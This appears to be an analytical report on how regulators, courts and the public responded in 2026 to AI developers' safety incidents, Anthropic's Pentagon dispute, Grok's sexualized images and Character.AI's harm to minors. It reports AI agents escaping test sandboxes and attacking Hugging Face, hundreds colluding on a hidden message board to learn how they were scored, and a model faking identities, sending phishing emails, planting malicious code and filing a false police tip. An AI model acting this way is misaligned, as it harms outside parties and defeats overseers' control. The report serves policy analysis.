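Meta's entry is unclear because its statement and the press reports appeared at about the same time. The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had altered the other company's internal environment, details that Meta's statement left out (Reuters, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, Claims Journal, 2026). A Meta spokesperson promised "a full retrospective once we have all the facts" (Maundrill, *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*, 2026).

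Google's delay is the most striking. If Irregular told all four developers in late July, Google knew for about seven weeks before the public did. During that time, three competitors drew heavy criticism for the same fault. Google may have needed some of those weeks to investigate, but Anthropic published within days of finding its breaches.

Irregular was not very open either. On August 7 Martin asked whether any of its other clients had the same problem, and a spokesperson declined to go into details. Irregular later said it had already told Google by then, so its refusal concealed at least one more case, and possibly others.

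xAI does not appear to have reported a comparable incident or to have denied having one. Nor do we know whether any startups were affected, since Irregular hasn't said which of its other clients ran tests on the faulty setup. A developer that never had its models tested this way would have nothing to report, and neither would one that had the same breach and never looked.

### The attack on Hugging Face

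OpenAI's larger incident had a different cause. During a cybersecurity evaluation in what OpenAI believed was a sealed environment, its agents used a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face's live systems. Martin calls this a genuine escape, unlike the Irregular cases, in which the connection was open from the start.

Constantin (2026) reports in *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* that more than 1,000 agents took part in the attack. METR, which investigated the attack in August, reported more precisely that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Reuters later reported that OpenAI's agents had already probed Hugging Face in May.

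Anthropic also had a serious incident outside the Irregular tests. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had created false identities online, inserted malicious code into a real software project and sent phishing emails to working programmers. The model had internet access by design in that test. The institute also detected unusual data transfers from its research systems during a test of an OpenAI model.

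The two companies that came under the most pressure also had the worst known incidents, so it is hard to separate the effect of disclosing from the effect of having more to disclose.

### Investigations and lawsuits

Politicians reacted within weeks. A group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents on the Hugging Face attack, and in August House Democrats pressed OpenAI and Anthropic for answers about their agents.

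The FTC's inquiry became public on September 30. A spokesperson said the agency had opened it over the summer and that it covered Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, as CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports. The spokesperson didn't name the other companies. The FTC also planned to request information from METR.

On October 14 the FTC sent formal demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Demands to outside organizations would follow. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively", and press reports carried no statement from Anthropic (Stanciuc 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

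The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on October 26, the day the company began pitching its shares to investors, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The agency said individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands, but it confirmed only Anthropic's by name. Anthropic had already warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny.

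As of that report, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only AI companies known to have received the FTC's demands for documents. There appears to be no public report since then that Meta or Google has received one. However, the FTC doesn't have to announce them and has said more are coming.

In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. Several other states had sued OpenAI in October, but those suits concerned the safety of its chatbot for users, including children.

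### Why OpenAI and Anthropic?

Of the four companies with the Irregular fault, the FTC sent its first demands to the two that disclosed it first. This is weak evidence that disclosure attracts pressure. An agency picking two of the four at random would choose those two one time in six, and the FTC surely wasn't picking at random.

Size doesn't explain which companies the FTC chose for its first round. Google and Meta are far larger than Anthropic by almost any measure, and both are familiar targets for regulators. Capability explains the choice somewhat better, because Meta's models trail those of the other three. But Google is also a frontier developer, so capability alone doesn't explain why the FTC left it out.

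The severity of the incidents is a better explanation, at least for OpenAI. Hundreds of agents attacking another company's live systems would justify an investigation regardless of how the public found out. An attack on that scale would also have been hard to hide, since the victim was a technology company that could have disclosed it.

California's lawsuit also suggests that disclosure by itself isn't enough to get a company sued. Anthropic, like OpenAI, is based in San Francisco and had published a detailed account of its own breaches, but the state sued only OpenAI, over the more serious attack.

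Severity explains less about Anthropic. On the Irregular fault alone, Anthropic and Google are fairly similar, since each had models that broke into three organizations through the same misconfiguration. Anthropic found the problem itself and published it in detail seven weeks earlier. Google's case had been public for almost four weeks when the FTC sent its demands, so the agency could have included Google.

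But the match is imperfect. Google had no publicly known equivalent of the UK incident, and Anthropic's October disclosure, described below, came less than a week before the demands. The FTC was drafting its demands by the end of September and may have settled on the first recipients before Google's case became public.

Anthropic's longer list of incidents is partly a result of disclosure. Suppose two developers each have 20 incidents. The first searches its records thoroughly and publishes the 16 it finds, while the second searches briefly and publishes the 4 it finds. Both published everything they found, but the first looks four times as dangerous. A regulator that goes by the number of reported incidents will investigate the developer that searched harder.

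The law may add to this effect. The FTC can act against conduct that is unfair or deceptive to consumers, and Brinsa argues that the agency's inquiry could turn voluntary safety statements into evidence. A company that publishes a long account of its safeguards is easier to accuse of deception than one that promises little, because investigators have more claims to check against its incident logs. The agency's request for marketing materials fits this reading. But a company that promises little can still face a claim of unfairness, and it is reasonable for a consumer agency to hold companies to their promises.

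It is also unclear whether the disclosures started the inquiry. A senior FTC official told the New York Post that Andrew Ferguson, the agency's chair, had opened it before the Hugging Face incident. But the same official said on September 30 that Ferguson had opened it "a few weeks ago", which is hard to reconcile with the first statement because OpenAI had disclosed the attack in July. If the first statement is right, the summer's disclosures can't have triggered the inquiry, though they probably shaped what the FTC asked for.

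The planned demands to outside evaluators are a different problem. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, report that the inquiry includes METR. METR may well hold useful evidence, but a 50-page demand would take up a far larger share of its small staff's time than of OpenAI's. Developers may also become less willing to give evaluators access if the FTC can obtain what evaluators learn. Losing that access would matter because METR's reviews are one of the few ways outsiders can tell a careful developer from one that only claims to be.

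### The visa applications

Anthropic's next disclosure went worse. On October 8 it told the State Department that during testing one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications, one in May and 19 in August, through a public form on the department's website. The department had processed none of the applications, and the model had not compromised any government systems, according to Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026).

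The next day Anthropic published a report on these and other unintended actions. Its models had exploited basic software flaws to run commands, submitted forms they shouldn't have and bypassed restrictions on access to public data. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description. Anthropic considered these incidents less severe than the earlier ones. It did not name the agencies and said some affected parties had asked it not to, as IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports.

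The Trump administration reacted angrily to what Axios quoted as Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems. Its Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force that Ferguson co-chairs, announced that every AI company must immediately notify the government of such incidents and fix them. According to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, the visa applications prompted this announcement, the task force's first action. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

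The administration had some reason to be annoyed. The State Department heard about the August applications at least five weeks after the model submitted them, and about the one from May after more than four months. But it is hard to say how fair the criticism was, because public accounts of the dispute don't give the date Anthropic discovered the applications. The company reported them promptly if it discovered them in early October, but waited weeks if it discovered them in August.

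Anthropic drew criticism after disclosing quickly in July and a White House mandate after disclosing late in October. A company watching this could conclude that it should report sooner, because delay adds to the damage, and that would make people safer. But it could also conclude that it should search its records less, which wouldn't improve safety. Hostile reactions to system cards create the same temptation.

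Google's case makes the lesson even less clear. Google did not tell the public for about seven weeks after Irregular says it informed the developers, and there was no comparable official reaction. One difference is that Claude's actions in October involved government websites, while Gemini broke into private companies. Officials may be more sensitive about their own systems.

The new rule applies to all AI companies, so on paper it doesn't disadvantage Anthropic. It might even help Anthropic, because a competitor that used to keep incidents to itself must now report them. Pressure on one developer that discloses incidents could therefore constrain those that disclose less.

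The rule has two weaknesses. According to Aydogan, the task force's statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. The rule, as publicly described, also requires notification and repair without setting a standard for how thoroughly developers must monitor their tests. A duty to report incidents does little unless companies also have to look for them, and the developers with the best monitoring will file the most reports.

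### What the companies changed

The case for outside pressure is strong here. The organizations that the models broke into had not agreed to any test, and some didn't know about the break-ins. Tim Hudson, the president of OpenSSL, a widely used security software project, told Maundrill that the incidents could no longer be dismissed as isolated. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio said that the companies were either staging a stunt or not paying enough attention. These critics blamed the developers as a group, including Meta, and did not single out the one that had published the most.

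Anthropic then restricted some kinds of internet access for models during testing, and Irregular began writing guidance on how to contain models in cybersecurity evaluations. By late August, AI developers and security firms were reconsidering how they test advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026).

OpenAI made the clearest improvement. When researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, began examining its internal monitoring, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. In October OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors all such runs, and all evaluations, for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

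It is hard to tell how much of this came from backlash. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts after a competitor's disclosure, months before the FTC sent any demands. OpenAI had its own strong reason to watch its agents more closely after they attacked another company. Outside researchers also pointed out specific gaps, which is more useful to engineers than public anger. Still, a company under investigation finds it harder to put off expensive safety work, and the prospect of explaining itself to Congress and the FTC probably helped.

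There is little sign that the pressure slowed Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic told investors that the FTC inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to its models. Its share sale still went ahead on November 19 and was the largest on record, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. No public evidence shows customers or researchers leaving either company for a less careful developer because of the break-ins. Customers avoiding companies with the Irregular fault would also have had to rule out Meta and, from mid-September, Google.

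## The US government's measures against Anthropic in 2026

Months before the FTC sent its demands, the Trump administration took two harsher measures against Anthropic. In February 2026, it ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. In June, the administration issued an export directive on two of Anthropic's newest models.

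Officials took these measures without being forced to by public anger. In the Pentagon dispute, the government wanted to use AI more freely than the developer would allow, which is nearly the opposite of what most people who are angry about AI want. The measures therefore can't show whether voters slow careful developers down. They are evidence about whether a company that openly states limits or dangers becomes a target, and about who gets its work afterwards.

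### The two uses Anthropic refused to allow

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. By the summer of 2025, Anthropic had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and had signed a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. This history comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), and neither side disputes most of it.

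Anthropic's terms of use for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system identifies a target, decides that the conditions for attacking it are met, and launches the strike on its own.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, one on surveillance and one on weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The company also believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the restricted weapons uses, given the harm a mistake might cause. Amodei told the Pentagon in January that the proposals were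 based on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave, including how they fail.

The refusal was thus partly an admission of a weakness in Anthropic's product, and rival products very likely have the same weakness. *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) describes a court filing in which nearly 50 Google and OpenAI employees, writing in a personal capacity, said that the best available AI systems could not "safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting". Their employers had apparently not pressed the point, since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders at a meeting on February 24 that he had many other vendors "that have never raised" such concerns.

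### The ban

At that meeting Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause and said he would designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply its models without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

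Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, that would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts, such as a boot maker's general accounting.

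The written justification came afterwards, in a four-page memo dated March 2 by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. Michael called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two courts

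Hegseth had relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. Both let the Pentagon exclude a supplier to reduce supply-chain risk, but they define that risk differently.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense procurement law that Congress passed after a 2010 review | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
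| Feared conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data theft, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Early ruling | March 26: Lin blocked the measures | April 8: the court refused to suspend the designation |
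| Main ruling | August 27: Lin held the measures unlawful | September 25: the court upheld the designation, 2–1 |

In April the D.C. Circuit left the designation in place but agreed to hear the case quickly. It compared the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the risk of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

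In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, had acted without giving it a chance to respond, and had gone beyond what section 3252 allows. She rejected only some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing and the claim that Trump had exceeded his own authority.

A month later, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion on section 4713. Much of the disagreement was about the word "manipulate". The two judges in the majority took it to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, with or without a bad motive. On that reading, the law covers a supplier because of "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the opinion. Judge Karen LeCraft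 Henderson argued in dissent that Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means, and that the majority's definition would cover any contractor willing to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, shares her worry. It isn't neutral, since it had filed a brief on Anthropic's side, but its concern follows directly from the majority's definition, under which an openly negotiated license term can now count as a supply-chain risk.

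Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the government may not enforce the wider ban covering all federal agencies and contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) confirmed after the September decision that Lin's ruling was still in effect.

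Neither case is necessarily over. The government appealed Lin's March order, and both sides asked to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the request because it has reversed decisions favoring the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

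### The government's case

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. It makes a better case for the government than the posts by Trump and Hegseth do. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that it can't both become part of military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". A supplier that can withhold or condition access to a critical tool creates an operational risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

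Suppose officers rely on one supplier's model to plan an operation, and halfway through, the supplier decides that the next step breaks its terms. It makes little difference to the officers whether the supplier is hostile or principled, because they can't replace the model the same day. Hegseth allowed six months for the switch.

The government could cite some facts in support of its position. Michael stated in a court declaration that in December Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. During a military operation, an Anthropic executive asked another Pentagon supplier how the military was using Claude. Claude had also refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the Pentagon had good reason to be unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

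Lin examined the same incidents and found much less cause for concern. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had confirmed before the ban that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the military operation. Once Anthropic has delivered a model for Pentagon systems, it can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down, and it has no technical way to enforce the contract's limits. By August the government had backed away from its earlier claim about secret access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

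That concession weakens the government's argument a good deal. In May two of the D.C. Circuit judges had focused on AI's unpredictability, and one called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the models that would replace Claude are equally unpredictable. Anthropic differed from their developers because it had said in advance what it would not agree to.

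The operational risk argument is also a good reason for the Pentagon to hire another contractor, a much milder step than the government took. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Concern about a private veto over military operations doesn't explain why the housing finance regulator had to drop Claude too.

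### Refusal or publicity?

The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted against Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, while Lin held that the government punished it for criticizing the Pentagon in public. This disagreement is relevant to whether openness attracts pressure.

Good evidence supports the first explanation. Hegseth tied his threat to the contract clause, so accepting it would probably have averted the ban. Anthropic had also campaigned for AI safety for years without losing its clearance. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon and received no designation.

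But the refusal alone doesn't explain how severe the response was. The two limits had been in the Pentagon's terms from the start, and no official had called them a supply-chain risk until newspapers covered the dispute. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk increased when Anthropic began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also complained that the company was using the negotiations for its own public relations. Trump acted the day after Amodei's public statement, before the deadline.

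The refusal probably caused the break, and the publicity probably made the punishment harsher. Both are discouraging for other developers, since Anthropic was being careful when it refused and open when it explained why. A company that privately worried about the same failures but signed the clause would have kept its contract.

Politics could explain the measures instead. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Amodei wrote to his staff that the Pentagon disliked the company partly because it hadn't supported the president. A company with the same limits but better relations with the White House might have lost only the contract. With one company and one administration, we can't separate the effect of politics from the effect of speaking out. As with the FTC's demands, size and capability alone don't explain the choice of target.

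The D.C. Circuit also drew on Anthropic's openness about its methods. To show that Claude might refuse military tasks, it quoted Amodei and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, on how the company trains the model to follow a written constitution. It introduced one such point with "As Anthropic admits". A developer that described its training less fully would have been harder to quote. But anyone who uses a chatbot can find out that it refuses some requests, so the disclosure probably made little difference to the outcome.

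### The June export directive

The second measure was an export directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the government issued on June 12. In response, Anthropic cut off all customers, including those in the United States, and later restored access. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had also backed Anthropic in the Pentagon case, objected that the government had not restricted comparable models.

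If the other models were comparable, this was an unequal burden, and potentially a heavier one than losing the Pentagon's business, because a company that loses its AI supplier can sign up with a competitor the same day. But the unequal treatment doesn't show that anything Anthropic had disclosed about the two models triggered it. Officials had been fighting Anthropic in public and in court since February, and might have singled it out for that reason instead.

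The interruption was also temporary. A customer who used a rival's model until Claude was available again moved some spending for a while, but no frontier research. The directive would have caused lasting displacement only if many customers had stayed away or Anthropic had lost enough income to cut back its work.

### Where the work went

The Pentagon dispute shows displacement more clearly than the previous cases. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI as "seemingly agreeing to terms Anthropic had rejected".

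The companies disagreed about what OpenAI had conceded. In a memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had supposedly agreed on as "safety theater". He was writing about his main competitor on the day he lost the contract, so his assessment is hardly impartial. Microsoft, a partner of Anthropic, was more hopeful in its own court filing, where it took the OpenAI deal as a sign that the Pentagon and Anthropic could also reach a compromise.

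For this kind of work, the displacement rate is probably close to 1. The military had decided to use AI and had other vendors available, so Anthropic's departure would not have reduced its demand by much. Under the break-even condition, even a slightly more hazardous replacement would then make things worse. But OpenAI's safety grade is close to Anthropic's, and the grades don't cover military use. Added harm would most likely come from the contract, if it allows surveillance or autonomous strikes that Anthropic's terms would have prohibited.

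Civilian agencies dropped Claude as well. Within about a week of Trump's post, the Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and many others had cancelled contracts, blocked access or told staff to stop using Claude. The Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "identify potential alternatives". Most of this happened before Lin blocked the order on March 26.

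Lin also documented one case in which a private company, an Anthropic partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, replaced Claude with a competing model for a project at the Food and Drug Administration. This is direct evidence of displacement, but Lin did not name the competitor, which could be nearly as careful as Anthropic or far less careful. The project also involved using AI, not developing frontier models.

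More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask how the measures would affect them. The company told the court that, if the restrictions took full effect, it could lose 50–100% of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026. Anthropic prepared these forecasts for a lawsuit in which predicting larger losses helped its case. The March ruling limited the measures before they had been in effect for a month.

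Parts of the government also kept working with Anthropic. In April the company briefed officials on Mythos, and Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. White House officials met Amodei that month for talks that Anthropic called productive. Having one of the strongest models seems to have protected the company from some of the consequences of the ban.

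### Effects on other vendors

The lost contracts may matter less than the lesson for other companies that sell AI to the government. In January, Hegseth had instructed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into all of its contracts for AI services. This rule applies to every vendor but burdens only those that want limits on how their AI is used. The designation showed those vendors how severe the consequences of asking for limits could be.

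Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic makes the same point in its request for a rehearing, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The associations and Anthropic both had an interest in the case, and these fears do not show that any vendor has dropped a safeguard. If some vendors do drop safeguards, the government's measures will have made Anthropic's replacements more dangerous as well as giving them more work.

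A more benign possibility is that vendors state their limits before the military depends on them, and the Pentagon buys from several suppliers so that no single refusal can stop an operation. That would address Thayer's concern without requiring vendors to stay silent about what their models can't do.

### Anthropic's business afterwards

The measures did not visibly slow Anthropic's frontier work. The company announced Mythos less than six weeks after Trump's order and released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. When it went public in November, investors bought about $81 billion of its shares, and the Associated Press reported that the first day of trading valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million, about 0.25% of the money raised.

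The share sale makes it hard to argue that the ban deprived Anthropic of the money it needed for research, though it doesn't show what the company would have earned without the dispute. A smaller developer with most of its income from government contracts might not have survived the same treatment, or might have agreed to the clause to avoid it.

Consumers, meanwhile, organized a boycott of ChatGPT. Unlike the government's measures, this was public backlash in the ordinary sense, and it targeted OpenAI, which had taken the Pentagon work that Anthropic turned down. The call for a boycott doesn't show how many people left ChatGPT, but any users who switched to Claude moved to the developer with the slightly better safety grade.

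## Backlash against xAI's Grok and Character.AI

xAI and Character.AI got into trouble for having too few limits on their chatbots in the same year that the Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping limits on its model. Both companies had much weaker reputations for safety than Anthropic. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok and had a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's index. Character.AI is a startup whose users chat with AI characters, some modeled on celebrities, cartoon figures or therapists. Neither company got into trouble by publishing its own test failures, so both are strong counterexamples to the claim that backlash falls mostly on careful or open developers.

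### The images

Grok has a public account on X, Elon Musk's social network, where users can ask it to alter a photo. On December 31, 2025, Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Users then flooded the account with requests to undress women and children in real photos or put them in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images in nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

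They used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of those images and another to judge whether a picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, classed about 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualized, including images of men and children. Grok produced 4.6 million images over the 11 days the center studied, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, so about 3 million would have been sexualized.

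The estimate for children scales up from 101 pictures in that sample: 101/20,000 × 4.6 million, or about 23,000. Sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The center counted underwear and swimwear as sexual, so some of these pictures may not have been illegal. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) calls at least 23,000 of them child sexual abuse material, which is more than this evidence supports. Musk also sued the center in 2023 over its research on X.

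Other counts are similar in scale, though. Genevieve Oh, a researcher quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), found about 6,700 suggestive or undressed images an hour over one day. That is about 160,000 a day, while Conger and colleagues' estimate implies 200,000. AI Forensics reported in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) that 53% of some 20,000 images showed people in minimal attire.

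### What X restricted, and what it left alone

X limited image creation to paying users on January 8, which greatly reduced the number of images. On January 14 it stopped Grok's account from making images of real people in revealing clothes. Regulators usually take longer to act, but the people pictured still waited one to two weeks for the main fixes.

Both restrictions applied only to X. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's own app and website still let users make sexual images in private. The company had first restricted the images that outsiders could see and count.

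The problem continued after January. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in October that Grok still made sexualized images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. The company says it acted promptly whenever "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

Little in xAI's earlier conduct suggests that it was careful. Vergnolle writes that, according to internal documents, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and that Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. European law requires X to assess the risks of its services every year, but none of X's three reports mentioned Grok, and one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". If staying quiet about risks protected a company from backlash, xAI should have been fairly safe.

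### How governments responded

Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations in January. In the US that did not amount to much at first. Bloomberg Law's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported on January 19 that Grok was still operating there with limited government intervention. The states were slower but went further, as Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reports. These are the main measures and what had come of them:

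| Authority | Action | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia and Indonesia | Announced bans on Grok | Bans were temporary |
| Ofcom, Britain's media regulator | Opened an investigation of X in January | Reached the decision stage in October |
| European Commission | Opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act | No decision by December 3 |
| French prosecutors | Suspect Musk of encouraging the scandal to inflate X's value | No known outcome |
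| European Union | Passed a ban on AI "nudification" tools | Took effect in early December |
| Virginia and Oregon | Sued Musk's companies under consumer protection laws | Filed on November 23 |

After eleven months, none of these cases appears to have led to a fine over the images. Ofcom did get one concrete change from X, which now blocks pornographic material for users who are under 18 or haven't verified their age. Ofcom has narrowed the rest of its investigation to illegal content and complaints.

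Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each willful violation, plus any profits from the alleged conduct. The total depends heavily on how a court counts violations. The penalty would be $25 million for 10,000 violations and $2.5 billion for a million.

Virginia's attorney general argues in the suit that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature", and that restricting the tool to paying users only made the abuse profitable. The state also quotes instructions in which xAI told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words like "teenage" don't necessarily mean a person is underage. xAI had published these instructions, so even a company that tied for last in Stanford's transparency index had disclosed something a state could use against it. But Virginia needed the instructions only to explain the harm, which was already visible on X.

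Private plaintiffs have also sued xAI, and the company has tried to shift the blame to users. In July it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly making child abuse images with Grok, according to *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### xAI's frontier work after January

Few signs suggest that the scandal slowed xAI's frontier work. On January 6, near the height of the scandal, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. The investors had probably decided before the images appeared, so the funding is weak evidence of how they reacted, but the company entered the dispute with plenty of money. The same day, X's head of product boasted of the highest engagement in the network's history, without mentioning the images.

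The backlash did not deter the Pentagon either. In mid-January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said it would put Grok on its networks. He was also pressing Anthropic at the time to drop its last two limits on military use, and six weeks later he declared the company a supply chain risk. Over those weeks Anthropic, which had the best safety grade, lost government work, while xAI gained some despite a failing grade. That fits the claim about careful developers quite well, except that the government's motive had nothing to do with public anger over AI.

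SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, has since taken over xAI and renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence. The AI business can now draw on a much larger company's money, which makes fines and legal fees easier to bear. But the states have also sued SpaceX, so the parent company has more to lose.

All of this evidence concerns money and customers, so it doesn't show whether a model came out late or whether researchers left because of the images. There is reason to expect a small effect on research, though, because the restrictions covered one feature of a consumer product, and xAI could comply with all of them without slowing the training of any model.

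The scandal does not seem to have made xAI much more careful in other respects. The company received a failing grade in the July index, months after the images appeared. It published a fuller safety framework as legal deadlines approached, and the timing suggests that the law prompted this more than the scandal did.

If the backlash had slowed xAI, it would probably have done some good. Virginia argues that most major developers built their products so that they could not make sexualized images. If those developers are less hazardous than xAI, slowing it reduces expected harm even if they take over all the work it would have done. Some people who wanted such pictures could instead use dedicated undressing sites or image models with downloadable weights, which are at least as hard to control but have far less reach than X. One of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people held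 43,000 videos at its peak, and Grok made more sexualized still images than that in a few hours.

### Character.AI and the deaths of minors

The backlash against Character.AI began with a wrongful-death suit in 2024, in which a family alleged that the company's chatbots had drawn a child into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship, reinforced his suicidal thoughts and contributed to his suicide. Several states then began investigating, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Other families sued over teenagers who had died or harmed themselves.

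In November 2025 Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters. In January 2026 the company and Google, a co-defendant in some of the cases, agreed to settle several of the families' lawsuits on undisclosed terms.

Minors were a substantial part of Character.AI's user base. Kentucky, which also sued, cited company records of more than 21.6 million US accounts (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). Of the US accounts, 2.1 million belonged to people who had said they were under 18 (Rijo, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, 2026). That is about a tenth, and the true share is probably higher, since children have a reason to lie about their age.

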